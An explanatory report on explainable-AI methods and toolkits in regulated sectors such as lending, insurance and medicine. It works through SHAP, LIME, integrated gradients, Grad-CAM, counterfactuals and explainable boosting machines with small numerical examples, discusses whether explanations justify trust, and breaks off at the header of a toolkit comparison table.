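# Explainable AI toolkits in regulated sectors: what they compute, who uses them, and whether their explanations justify trust

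## What an AI explanation is and who needs one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research and software aimed at making the output of complex models understandable to people. An explanation describes why a trained model produced a given output, or how the model behaves in general. XAI toolkits are software libraries that generate these explanations. Banks, insurers and hospitals use them to check their models, satisfy regulators and give reasons to the people affected. Many developers of these methods also expected explanations to help people decide when to trust a model, but this is now disputed.

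### A lender's model

A mortgage lender wants to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, or stop repaying. Its records of past loans include the size of each loan relative to the value of the house, the interest rate, the age of the mortgage and other facts, along with whether the borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a rule for estimating the chance of default from such facts. This rule is called the model. The facts it uses are its features, and its estimate for one applicant, say an 8% chance of default, is a prediction.

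A lending decision can also depend on rules outside the model. For example, the lender may refuse everybody above 5%. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that working systems usually surround a model with business rules like this one and blacklists. An explanation of how the model arrived at 8% doesn't explain why the cutoff is 5%.

In the Bank of England working paper *Machine learning explainability in finance*, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) built a model of mortgage default from data on 6 million UK mortgages. Two of the team, Jung and Bracke (2019), compared it with a simpler linear model by plotting predicted risk against the interest rate. The linear model gave a straight line, which shows anybody how a higher rate changes the predicted risk. The machine-learning model gave an uneven scatter of dots. To find the predicted risk at a rate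 of 10%, which is outside the plotted range, a lender can extend the straight line but has to test the machine-learning model.

A model of this second kind is a black-box model, meaning that a person cannot directly follow how it gets from input to output. This is usually because the model is complex, but even a simple model is a black box to its users if its workings are kept secret. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, observe that firms selling models to banks may be reluctant to disclose how the models work.

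### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way around the problem is to use an interpretable model, meaning one that people can read, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, also qualifies, though Górski (2026) adds in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that reading it takes some expertise. A model's size matters as much as its form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that people can't in practice understand a linear model with thousands of features, even though its form is readable.

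The alternative is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Many such methods need no access to the model's interior. They change the inputs and summarise how the output changes. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, calculates these numbers by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on similar inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which derives them from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For images, a saliency map marks the pixels that most affected the output. A counterfactual explanation states a small change that would have altered the decision. For example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 would have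 got the loan with an income of £45,000.

Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a second piece of software, which approximates the model and can misrepresent it.

The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" have no settled meanings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use the first for understanding how a model works inside and the second for understanding why it gave an output. They note that the US standards institute NIST roughly reverses these meanings. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an IBM toolkit, treats the words as near synonyms. The distinction between a readable model and an explanation added later is more reliable than either label.

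Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. In a working paper, Jung and Bracke built a global explanation by averaging local ones over thousands of individual cases. The age of the mortgage was the most important driver of default risk overall, but for a particular borrower the main driver might be the high price of the house. They found that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans, so the average describes some borrowers badly and does not explain why a lender refused a particular person.

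### Five audiences

Developers want to find faults in their models. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data scores well in testing but fails on new patients. The fault is very hard to detect from the raw predictions, but it is easy to spot when a list of influential features has the ID number near the top. Developers also want to know where the model is more and less confident, so they can improve it.

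In a bank, a validator then examines the model independently of the people who built it. The validator has to judge whether the model suits its purpose and whether its assumptions are sound. A handful of local explanations doesn't help much with this, so validators need a global account of the model and documentation of its limits. They also need some idea of how the model will behave in conditions absent from its training data, which Jung and Bracke regard as the hardest kind of explanation to supply.

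Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks and insurers, want to establish that a firm understands its own model and that the model complies with the law. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that a supervisor "is unlikely to trust the results" of a model when nobody can understand them, but they do not expect a yes-or-no answer, since a model may be explainable only "to a certain extent". Staff of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, made a similar point in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'*. They proposed aiming for "sufficient interpretability", where how much is sufficient depends on the use and on who is asking.

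A clinician treating one patient can check a model's explanation against their own medical knowledge. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. Arya and colleagues suggest that a doctor may do better with known cases that resemble the patient and had the same diagnosis.

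A refused applicant usually wants to know the main reasons and what they could do about them, not how the model works. Górski imagines a refusal in which the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% of the result. That figure and the matching counterfactual (be 50 or younger) may both be accurate, but the applicant can't act on either, whereas they could act on advice to cancel some credit cards. They could, however, use the age figure as evidence in a discrimination claim. The software can explain why the system denied someone credit, which is a question about the model, but the applicant may want to know why they are not creditworthy, which is a question about their finances. Martens and colleagues warn that even experienced data scientists confuse the two.

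These needs can conflict. Telling an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan helps the applicant but discloses the bank's threshold. A list of a hundred influential features might interest a developer but would confuse almost any customer. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (2023), Davis, Lo and colleagues responded by matching tools to each group's questions and modifying some of the tools to suit. The groups also overlap. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people adopted the viewpoints of roles other than their own and needed both global and local explanations.

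At least in the early years, engineers and data scientists were the main users of local explanations, according to the interviews with organisations in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). They used the explanations to audit models before release. Few organisations passed explanations on to the people affected by the decisions.

### A short history

People have wanted explanations from AI systems for about as long as those systems have given advice. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component. Systems of that era reasoned by explicit logical steps, so they could print a trace of their reasoning, although users often found it unsatisfying. By the 1990s researchers were trying to explain neural networks, which offer no such trace. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the abbreviation XAI dates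 from a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues.

It became common through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and launched it in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. The programme assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrated this trade-off with a graph they called notional, and others have since questioned the assumption. On the UK mortgage data, the simple and the complex model had very similar main drivers.

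Meanwhile, two methods from the University of Washington gave practitioners software they could install. Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in February 2016. Lundberg and Lee followed with SHAP in May 2017 and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, shared one mathematical form. From 2018 onwards, companies and research groups gathered these and other methods into toolkits, and in 2019 Arya and colleagues compared nine of them, including IBM's own AI Explainability 360. The DARPA programme ended in 2021 and left behind a public toolkit, XAITK.

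### Four questions, and the claim in dispute

An explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another, so it helps to ask four questions separately. Is the explanation faithful to what the model computes? Do the people who receive it understand it? Does it improve their decisions? Does it justify their trust in the model?

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that the main reason was unstable employment, but the model contains no employment data. Martens and colleagues give this as an example of an unfaithful explanation. The applicant may still understand and believe it, because an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it looks, is independent of its faithfulness. A chart of SHAP values can fail in the opposite way, by being correct but unclear to someone who has never seen one.

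Understanding an AI system does not guarantee better decisions. DARPA planned for this by measuring user satisfaction, users' mental models, task performance and appropriate trust separately. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, from July 2021, summarised user studies with about 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. In one study, radiologists who saw example images chosen to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence that they understood the software, but it does not show whether they diagnosed any better with it.

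Trust in a model is justified when the reasons for it depend on whether the model is reliable for the decision at hand. An explanation can therefore help by lowering trust in an unreliable model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The experiment was small, its subjects were trained, and the fault was obvious once the explanations revealed it, so it probably shows explanations at their most useful.

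In the same paper, an image model labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and the explanation pointed to the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this should raise trust in the model because the mistake was reasonable. They may be right, but a user who needs to identify this guitar correctly would then trust the model more when it is wrong.

It is disputed whether showing reasons makes a model's decisions worthy of trust. Building trust has been a central aim of the field. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) reviewed 58 works and found that 26 gave building trust in the model as a goal. Lundberg and Lee wrote that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". Ribeiro and colleagues were more careful, arguing that explanations matter for getting people to trust and use machine learning effectively if the explanations are faithful and intelligible.

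Critics dispute the claim for different reasons. Martens and colleagues accept that explanations can be vital, but argue that many fail the conditions and so create an illusion of accountability. Górski goes further, arguing that a technical explanation would fall short even if it met them. Such an explanation describes how the model produced a score, but a person refused credit is owed a justification, meaning reasons that stand up under legal, procedural and social norms. On this view, a bank could accurately report every weight in its model without showing that the refusal was justified.

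## How the main explanation methods work

What an explanation can justify depends on what the software calculated to produce it. A model with only two features is small enough for a reader to follow the calculation by hand. Suppose a lender's model considers whether an applicant has missed payments and whether they have high debt. It puts the risk of default at 0.04 for an applicant with neither, 0.10 with missed payments only, 0.14 with high debt only and 0.40 with both. The lender refuses an applicant who has both.

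Missed payments alone add 0.06 to the risk, and high debt alone adds 0.10. Together they add 0.36, so 0.20 of the increase appears only when both are present. This extra 0.20 is an interaction, which a feature attribution method has to divide between the two features. The method also needs a rule for estimating what the model would have predicted without a feature, since most models can't run with an input missing. Methods that make these two choices differently can give different numbers for the same applicant.

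Model-agnostic methods, such as LIME, work on any model. Model-specific methods use the structure of one family of models, such as decision trees or neural networks, often to run faster. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods this way and by data type, since a ranked list of features suits a loan application and a highlighted region suits a scan.

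### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players in a game. If the players join one at a time, each player's contribution is the increase in the payoff when they arrive, which depends on who is already there. A player's Shapley value is their average contribution over all possible orders of arrival. SHAP explains a model's prediction by treating the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

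For a model with M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others are absent.

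To represent absence, the software usually fills in values from the background data, a set of reference cases, and averages the resulting predictions. Let the background data be ten people. Six have neither problem, three have high debt only, and one has both. The simplest approach replaces each absent feature independently of the features that stay fixed:

| Fixed at the applicant's value | Calculation | Expected risk |
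|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.14 + 1 × 0.40) / 10 | 0.106 |
| Missed payments | 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.10 | 0.220 |
| High debt | 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.14 | 0.166 |
| Both | the model's own prediction | 0.400 |

If missed payments are added first, they raise the expected risk from 0.106 to 0.220, an increase of 0.114. If they are added second, after high debt, they raise it from 0.166 to 0.400, an increase of 0.234. The average increase is 0.174. High debt raises the risk by 0.060 when added first and 0.180 when added second, an average of 0.120. The two averages sum to 0.294, the total increase from 0.106 to 0.400. On these figures, the lender would tell the applicant that missed payments were the main reason.

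Lundberg and Lee justify the method by three properties. Local accuracy means that the values and the starting point add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a value of zero. Consistency means that a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features. They proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

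Not every attribution method is consistent. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a tree that scores disease risk at 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everybody else. An older method, which credits features in the order the tree splits on them, gives fever 20 points and cough 40. A modified tree adds 10 points whenever there is a cough, so cough matters more. But this tree splits on cough first, and the older method's credit for cough falls to 25, while the Shapley value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

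The uniqueness theorem holds for a given definition of v but doesn't determine which definition to use. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes this dependence explicit, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says the correct link between a model and the game is still a source of controversy. A lender can therefore cite the theorem to justify how it divided credit among the features, but not to justify its choice of background data.

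### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula requires v for every possible set of features. Two features have four sets, and 30 features have more than a billion, so software needs shortcuts.

KernelSHAP works on any model. Its inputs are the model, the case to explain and the background data. It samples sets of features, fills in the absent ones, records the predictions and fits a linear function to them by weighted regression. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. A set S gets the weight

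(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets get the most weight. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fitted function to match the starting point and the prediction exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that regression over all the sets with these weights recovers the Shapley values, so the error comes from sampling and from the treatment of absent features. The cost is many calls to the model for each explanation. The documentation for SHAP describes KernelSHAP as slower than the versions built for particular types of model.

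For a linear model with independent features, the values take very little computation. Each one equals the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's figure and the average.

TreeSHAP explains decision trees and models that add up many trees. It follows the branch that matches the applicant when a feature is present, and follows both branches when the feature is absent, weighting them by the share of training cases that went each way. Repeating this for every possible set of present features would take time proportional to TL2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP instead sends all the sets down each tree together and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf, which reduces the time to TLD², where D is the maximum depth. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction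 from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. The result has no sampling error, but it is exact only for this way of treating absent features.

### Background data and the main reason

If we replace the ten people with approved applicants who have neither problem, the starting point becomes 0.04. Missed payments add 0.06 if they arrive first and 0.26 if they arrive second, for an average of 0.16. High debt adds 0.10 or 0.30, for an average of 0.20. The values again sum correctly, this time to 0.36. High debt is now the main reason for the refusal, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

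The reversal occurs because some of the background group were also heavily in debt, which put missed payments ahead. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that when features are replaced independently, SHAP values for a background group are the average of the values calculated against each member separately. Against each of the six people with neither problem, missed payments get 0.16 and high debt gets 0.20. Against each of the three with only high debt, missed payments get 0.26 and debt gets zero, because the applicant also has high debt and it can't account for any of the difference between them. The person with both problems has the same risk as the applicant and contributes nothing to either value. Averaging over all ten again gives 0.174 for missed payments and 0.120 for debt.

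Both explanations are correct, but one explains why the applicant's risk is above the average for the ten people, and the other why it is above that of a problem-free customer. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) advises choosing a background that suits the comparison the explanation should make, and adds that nobody can usefully interpret the values without access to the background. A refusal letter that lists two main reasons but omits the comparison group is incomplete.

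The effect also appears in more realistic data. *Do not explain without context* (2021) explained the credit score of one borrower who had defaulted, using three reference groups: all customers, those who had repaid, and those who had defaulted. Feature importance depended on the group. Monthly income was the most important feature when the borrower was compared with all customers or with those who had repaid. These two explanations were similar because most customers had repaid.

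A lender has some freedom in choosing what to compare applicants with. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) suggests a single well-known reference point, such as a "perfect candidate", when the readers are not technical. The explanation could then show an applicant how far their income fell short of the ideal and how much this lowered their chances. The lender could instead use a representative sample to compare the applicant with the population. The perfect candidate is easier to understand, but it's a demanding standard, and an applicant may care more about how they differ from people who were only just approved.

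*RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing the training data or the full dataset as the background has a negligible effect as long as the two have the same distribution. This is compatible with the reversal above, which came from switching to a different population. A bank that redraws a large random sample of all its applicants should see little change, but it may see a considerable one if it switches from all applicants to approved ones.

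### Breaking or keeping correlations

The ten-person calculation combined the applicant's missed payments with other people's debts. In six of the ten cases, this produced a person with missed payments but no high debt, a combination that nobody in the background data has. The model returns 0.10 for such a person, but this figure may rest on very little evidence. *RelShap* warns that filling in absent features can create such unrealistic combinations.

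The alternative keeps the correlations by averaging only over people who match the applicant on the features held fixed. Only one of the ten has missed payments, and that person also has high debt, so fixing missed payments gives an expected risk of 0.40. Four people have high debt, and their average risk is 0.205. Missed payments now get 0.2445 and high debt gets 0.0495. Debt loses most of its credit because, in this group, missed payments imply high debt.

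| Background and treatment | Starting risk | Missed payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, correlations broken | 0.106 | 0.174 | 0.120 |
| Ten people, correlations kept | 0.106 | 0.2445 | 0.0495 |
| Problem-free approved applicants | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The version that breaks correlations is usually called interventional, or marginal, and the version that keeps them is called observational, or conditional. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the interventional version as true to the model, because it credits only features that the model uses. The observational version is true to the data, because it respects how features occur together, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. For a second model that puts risk at 0.40 for anyone with missed payments and at 0.04 for everybody else, the observational method still gives high debt a value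 of 0.027, purely because debt is correlated with missed payments. A validator checking whether a model uses a forbidden characteristic could easily misread such a number.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* concludes that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the application. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes interventional values as useful for models that rely on few features, and observational values as better where inputs are highly correlated. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends breaking correlations when explaining the model itself, and keeping them when explaining the wider system if impossible combinations of inputs would cause problems. A refusal notice describes what the model did with an applicant's data, so interventional values seem the better fit, provided somebody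 checks how the model behaves on unusual combinations of inputs.

Neither version measures causes in the world. If missed payments lead to fees and so to more debt, they affect risk indirectly as well as directly. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes indirect effects by estimating how changing one feature would change the others. This requires a causal diagram, which a lender may not have. The word "interventional" can mislead because most writing about SHAP uses it for replacing a model's inputs, while *Rational Shapley Values* uses it for the causal version.

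### LIME

LIME begins by translating a case into simple yes-or-no components that a person can recognise, such as the presence of a word in a text or of a patch in an image. It then switches random components off, runs the model on each altered case and fits a small linear model to the results. The explanation is the model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model, z is an altered case, and z′ is its description in yes-or-no form. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original case grows, at a rate set by the width σ. The penalty Ω(g) limits the length of the explanation, for example to ten components. Ribeiro and colleagues select the components with lasso, a standard statistical procedure, and then calculate their weights by least squares.

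The lending example shows how LIME differs from SHAP. Suppose each problem removed from the applicant halves the weight of a case. Fitting a line to the four combinations then gives about 0.19 for missed payments and 0.23 for high debt. The line predicts 0.378 for the applicant instead of 0.40, because a straight line can't reproduce the interaction and so can't match all four points. With KernelSHAP's weights, the fit gives exactly 0.16 and 0.20, and the line passes through both the applicant and the starting point. Lundberg and Lee attribute LIME's violations of local accuracy or consistency to its weights and penalty, which its developers chose by rule of thumb.

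LIME's running time depends on how long the model takes to make one prediction and how many samples LIME uses. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a 1,000-tree random forest in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image prediction from Google's Inception network took about 10 minutes.

The output can be informative. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. One explanation listed words from the message headers, including "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples. Of those examples, 99% were in the atheism class.

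LIME also can't express some explanations. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of image patches will reveal the reason, since the colour affects every patch. If the model curves sharply even close to the case, a linear explanation may not be faithful. The software can report how well g fits the sampled cases alongside the explanation, which gives the reader some warning.

### Integrated gradients

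A neural network's gradient measures how quickly its output changes as each input changes slightly. Gradients are quick to compute, but on their own they can miss an important input. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method based only on that gradient assigns the input no importance, even though the input produced the whole output.

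Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x. The value for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where F is the network and α marks the position along the line. The user supplies the network, the input and a baseline, often a black image. The software computes gradients at evenly spaced points, averages them and multiplies by the distance between baseline and input. Between 20 and 300 points usually suffice, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The values should add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. This gives users a quick check on whether they took enough steps.

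Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes agree. If the two problems in the lending example are quantities m and d between 0 and 1, the risk can be written as 0.04 + 0.06m + 0.10d + 0.20md. For m = d = 1 and a problem-free baseline, integrated gradients attributes 0.16 to m and 0.20 to d, the same as SHAP. The methods differ when the output is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since raising x₂ alone would not change the output. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

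Integrated gradients was originally supported by claims that only it satisfied certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the theory with four other sets of axioms. Within a class of attribution methods, only integrated gradients satisfies each set. As with SHAP, these results assume that the user has already chosen a baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the input gets zero attribution however much it influenced the output, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. This matters when the evidence in a scan is a dark area.

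### Grad-CAM saliency maps

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a saliency map for a convolutional network, a kind of neural network often used for images. The network applies many filters to an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to things like parts of objects but the grid still preserves their positions.

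The user supplies an image and a class, such as "dog". The software runs the image through the network and then calculates how the score y for the class would change with each cell of each feature map Aᵏ. Averaging over the Z cells of a map gives the map's importance:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The saliency map is a weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative results set to zero:

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

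ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it because negative areas probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. The map therefore shows a clinician evidence for a diagnosis but none of the evidence against it.

Grad-CAM takes much less computation than LIME for images. It needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, with no retraining, so it's typically about ten times as efficient as methods that run the network on many altered images. But its maps are coarse. For two well-known networks, the map is only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the whole image. It can show where a cat is, but not that the cat's stripes led the network to choose "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues recover some detail by multiplying the map by a finer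 gradient image. Even then, the map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so a model that responds to the shape of a spot and one that responds to its brightness could produce similar maps. The cell values also don't add up to the score, unlike the values from SHAP or integrated gradients.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation can point to a different feature from an attribution. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose risk is above 0.12. If the applicant reduced their debt, their risk would fall to 0.10 and they would get the loan. Removing only their missed payments would leave their risk at 0.14, so they would still be refused, even though SHAP with the ten-person background ranked missed payments first. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) makes the general point that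 changing the most important feature may not be enough to reverse a decision.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) set out the basic method. It takes the model f, a case x and a desired output y′, and searches for a nearby case x′ that minimises

λ [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

The software raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. The distance d determines which changes count as small. The paper recommends adding up the change in each feature, divided by how much the feature typically varies:

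d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. This distance favours explanations that change few features.

The paper shows how much the choice of distance matters with a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. Each counterfactual changed a student's data so that the model would predict an average grade. With an ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, one student's counterfactual had an impossible earlier grade average of −1.6. With the recommended distance, the same student's counterfactual changed only the test score, from 48 to 32.4. For both black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves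 race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

A single counterfactual may ask for something the applicant can't do. Mothilal and colleagues therefore generate k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together by minimising

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't get the desired decision y, the second penalises large changes, and the third rewards variety. K is a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant grows as they become more different. Users can set limits on a feature or mark it as unchangeable. The search requires a model with usable gradients, takes up to 5,000 steps, and may still fail to find a valid counterfactual.

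Mothilal and colleagues say that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model because they report its actual outputs. This is an advantage over LIME, which relies on an approximation. But the guarantee covers only the model's response to the altered inputs, and it no longer holds if the lender changes the model before the applicant reapplies. Nor does it ensure that the suggested change is possible. A search that treats features as independent can recommend impossible changes, such as getting a higher degree while becoming younger. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such advice with causal rules. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* defends not using a causal model, partly because applicants can use simple counterfactuals to check their data for errors, and partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain.

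### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an interpretable model, so it needs no separate method to explain it. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its form as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature affects the prediction, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The function g converts between the scale on which the terms add up and the scale of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the terms usually add up to the log-odds of that outcome.

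Like other boosted models, this one builds its prediction from many small corrections, but each correction may use only one feature. The training algorithm cycles through the features repeatedly, making a very small correction each time, so that their order doesn't matter and correlated features share the credit more evenly. It then detects useful pairs of features and adds terms for them. To make a prediction, the model looks up each term's value in a table and adds the values. Training is somewhat slower than for similar methods, but prediction is very fast.

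If the lending model took this form on the probability scale, the refusal would break down into 0.04 for the constant, 0.06 for missed payments, 0.10 for high debt and 0.20 for the combination. The interaction would not have to be divided between the two features, and these terms would be the model itself, not an estimate of it. SHAP can also report interactions separately for tree models, but an EBM is built only from terms for single features and pairs. It will therefore miss any effect of three or more features on risk that pairs can't capture.

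The resulting loss of accuracy seems to vary. Nori and colleagues compared EBMs with four other models on five datasets, using a score in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On predicting income, the EBM and the boosted-tree model LightGBM both scored 0.928, and logistic regression scored 0.907. On credit fraud, the EBM scored 0.975, slightly below logistic regression at 0.979 and XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, at 0.981. LightGBM scored only 0.685 on fraud, probably because every model used default settings. The comparison comes from the EBM's developers and covers only five datasets, but it counts against the assumption that a readable model must be much less accurate. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) extended the comparison to insurance pricing, where it found that EBMs had received little attention.

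EBMs also become harder to read as they grow. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that training on 300 features produces at least 300 terms, because the algorithm visits every feature in turn. Each curve is readable by itself, but a validator would have to inspect hundreds, and a lender would still have to choose which few to mention to an applicant.

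## Which toolkits exist and what they supply

Data scientists rarely program these methods themselves. They install a free library or pay for a cloud service, and the software determines many details that affect an explanation, such as how to represent an absent feature. A bank that uses this software depends on whoever maintains it.

### Kinds of toolkit

Some libraries, such as SHAP, LIME and DiCE, supply a single method. SHAP's project page lists support for tree models built with five popular tools, along with neural networks and language models. LIME explains classifiers of text, tables and images. According to its project page, it needs only a function that takes in the data and returns a probability for each class. Mothilal and colleagues released DiCE to generate varied counterfactuals.

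Some toolkits combine several explanation methods and let users run them with similar commands. IBM's AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) includes methods that find similar past cases or produce short rules. Microsoft's InterpretML trains explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and also applies post-hoc methods to black-box models. DALEX, from researchers in Warsaw, works in R and Python. Salesforce's OmniXAI explains models that use tables, images, text or time series.

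Alibi, from the London company Seldon, has 16 methods, according to its entry in PyPI, the main public index of Python software (*Algorithms for monitoring and explaining machine learning models*). One method produces anchors, which are rules that nearly guarantee a prediction. For the refused applicant, an anchor might be "missed payments and high debt", if the model almost always predicts a high risk for people with both, whatever their other features. Two other methods score the model's confidence in a prediction, which an attribution doesn't show.

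A user can rarely run every method in a toolkit. In Alibi, anchors and KernelSHAP need only the model's predictions, but integrated gradients require a neural network built with TensorFlow. Most of Alibi's counterfactual methods need a model with usable gradients, which decision trees lack. A lender with a boosted-tree model would need the one counterfactual method that learns by trial and error from the model's predictions. Meta's Captum supplies integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and related methods for networks built with PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow.

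Shapash, a dashboard from the French insurer MAIF, displays attributions from libraries such as SHAP in a web page with readable labels. The large cloud providers have also built services on familiar methods. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify calculates SHAP values, Google's Vertex Explainable AI was designed around sampled Shapley values and integrated gradients, and Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard combines InterpretML with DiCE. A bank that moves from a library to one of these services may therefore get much the same calculation, but with less control over the version it runs.

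### Licences and releases

Some of the libraries are maintained much more actively than others. SHAP published version 0.54.1 in October 2026. InterpretML had 15 releases in the year to May 2026, according to *interpret-core*, a version list on piwheels, a site that repackages Python software. LIME's latest release was in June 2020, according to piwheels' *lime*, and PyPI's *lime 0.2.0.1* still listed that version in November 2026. Alibi's latest release was in April 2024, according to piwheels' *alibi*.

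| Toolkit | Owner or origin | Methods | Models | Licence | Latest release | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
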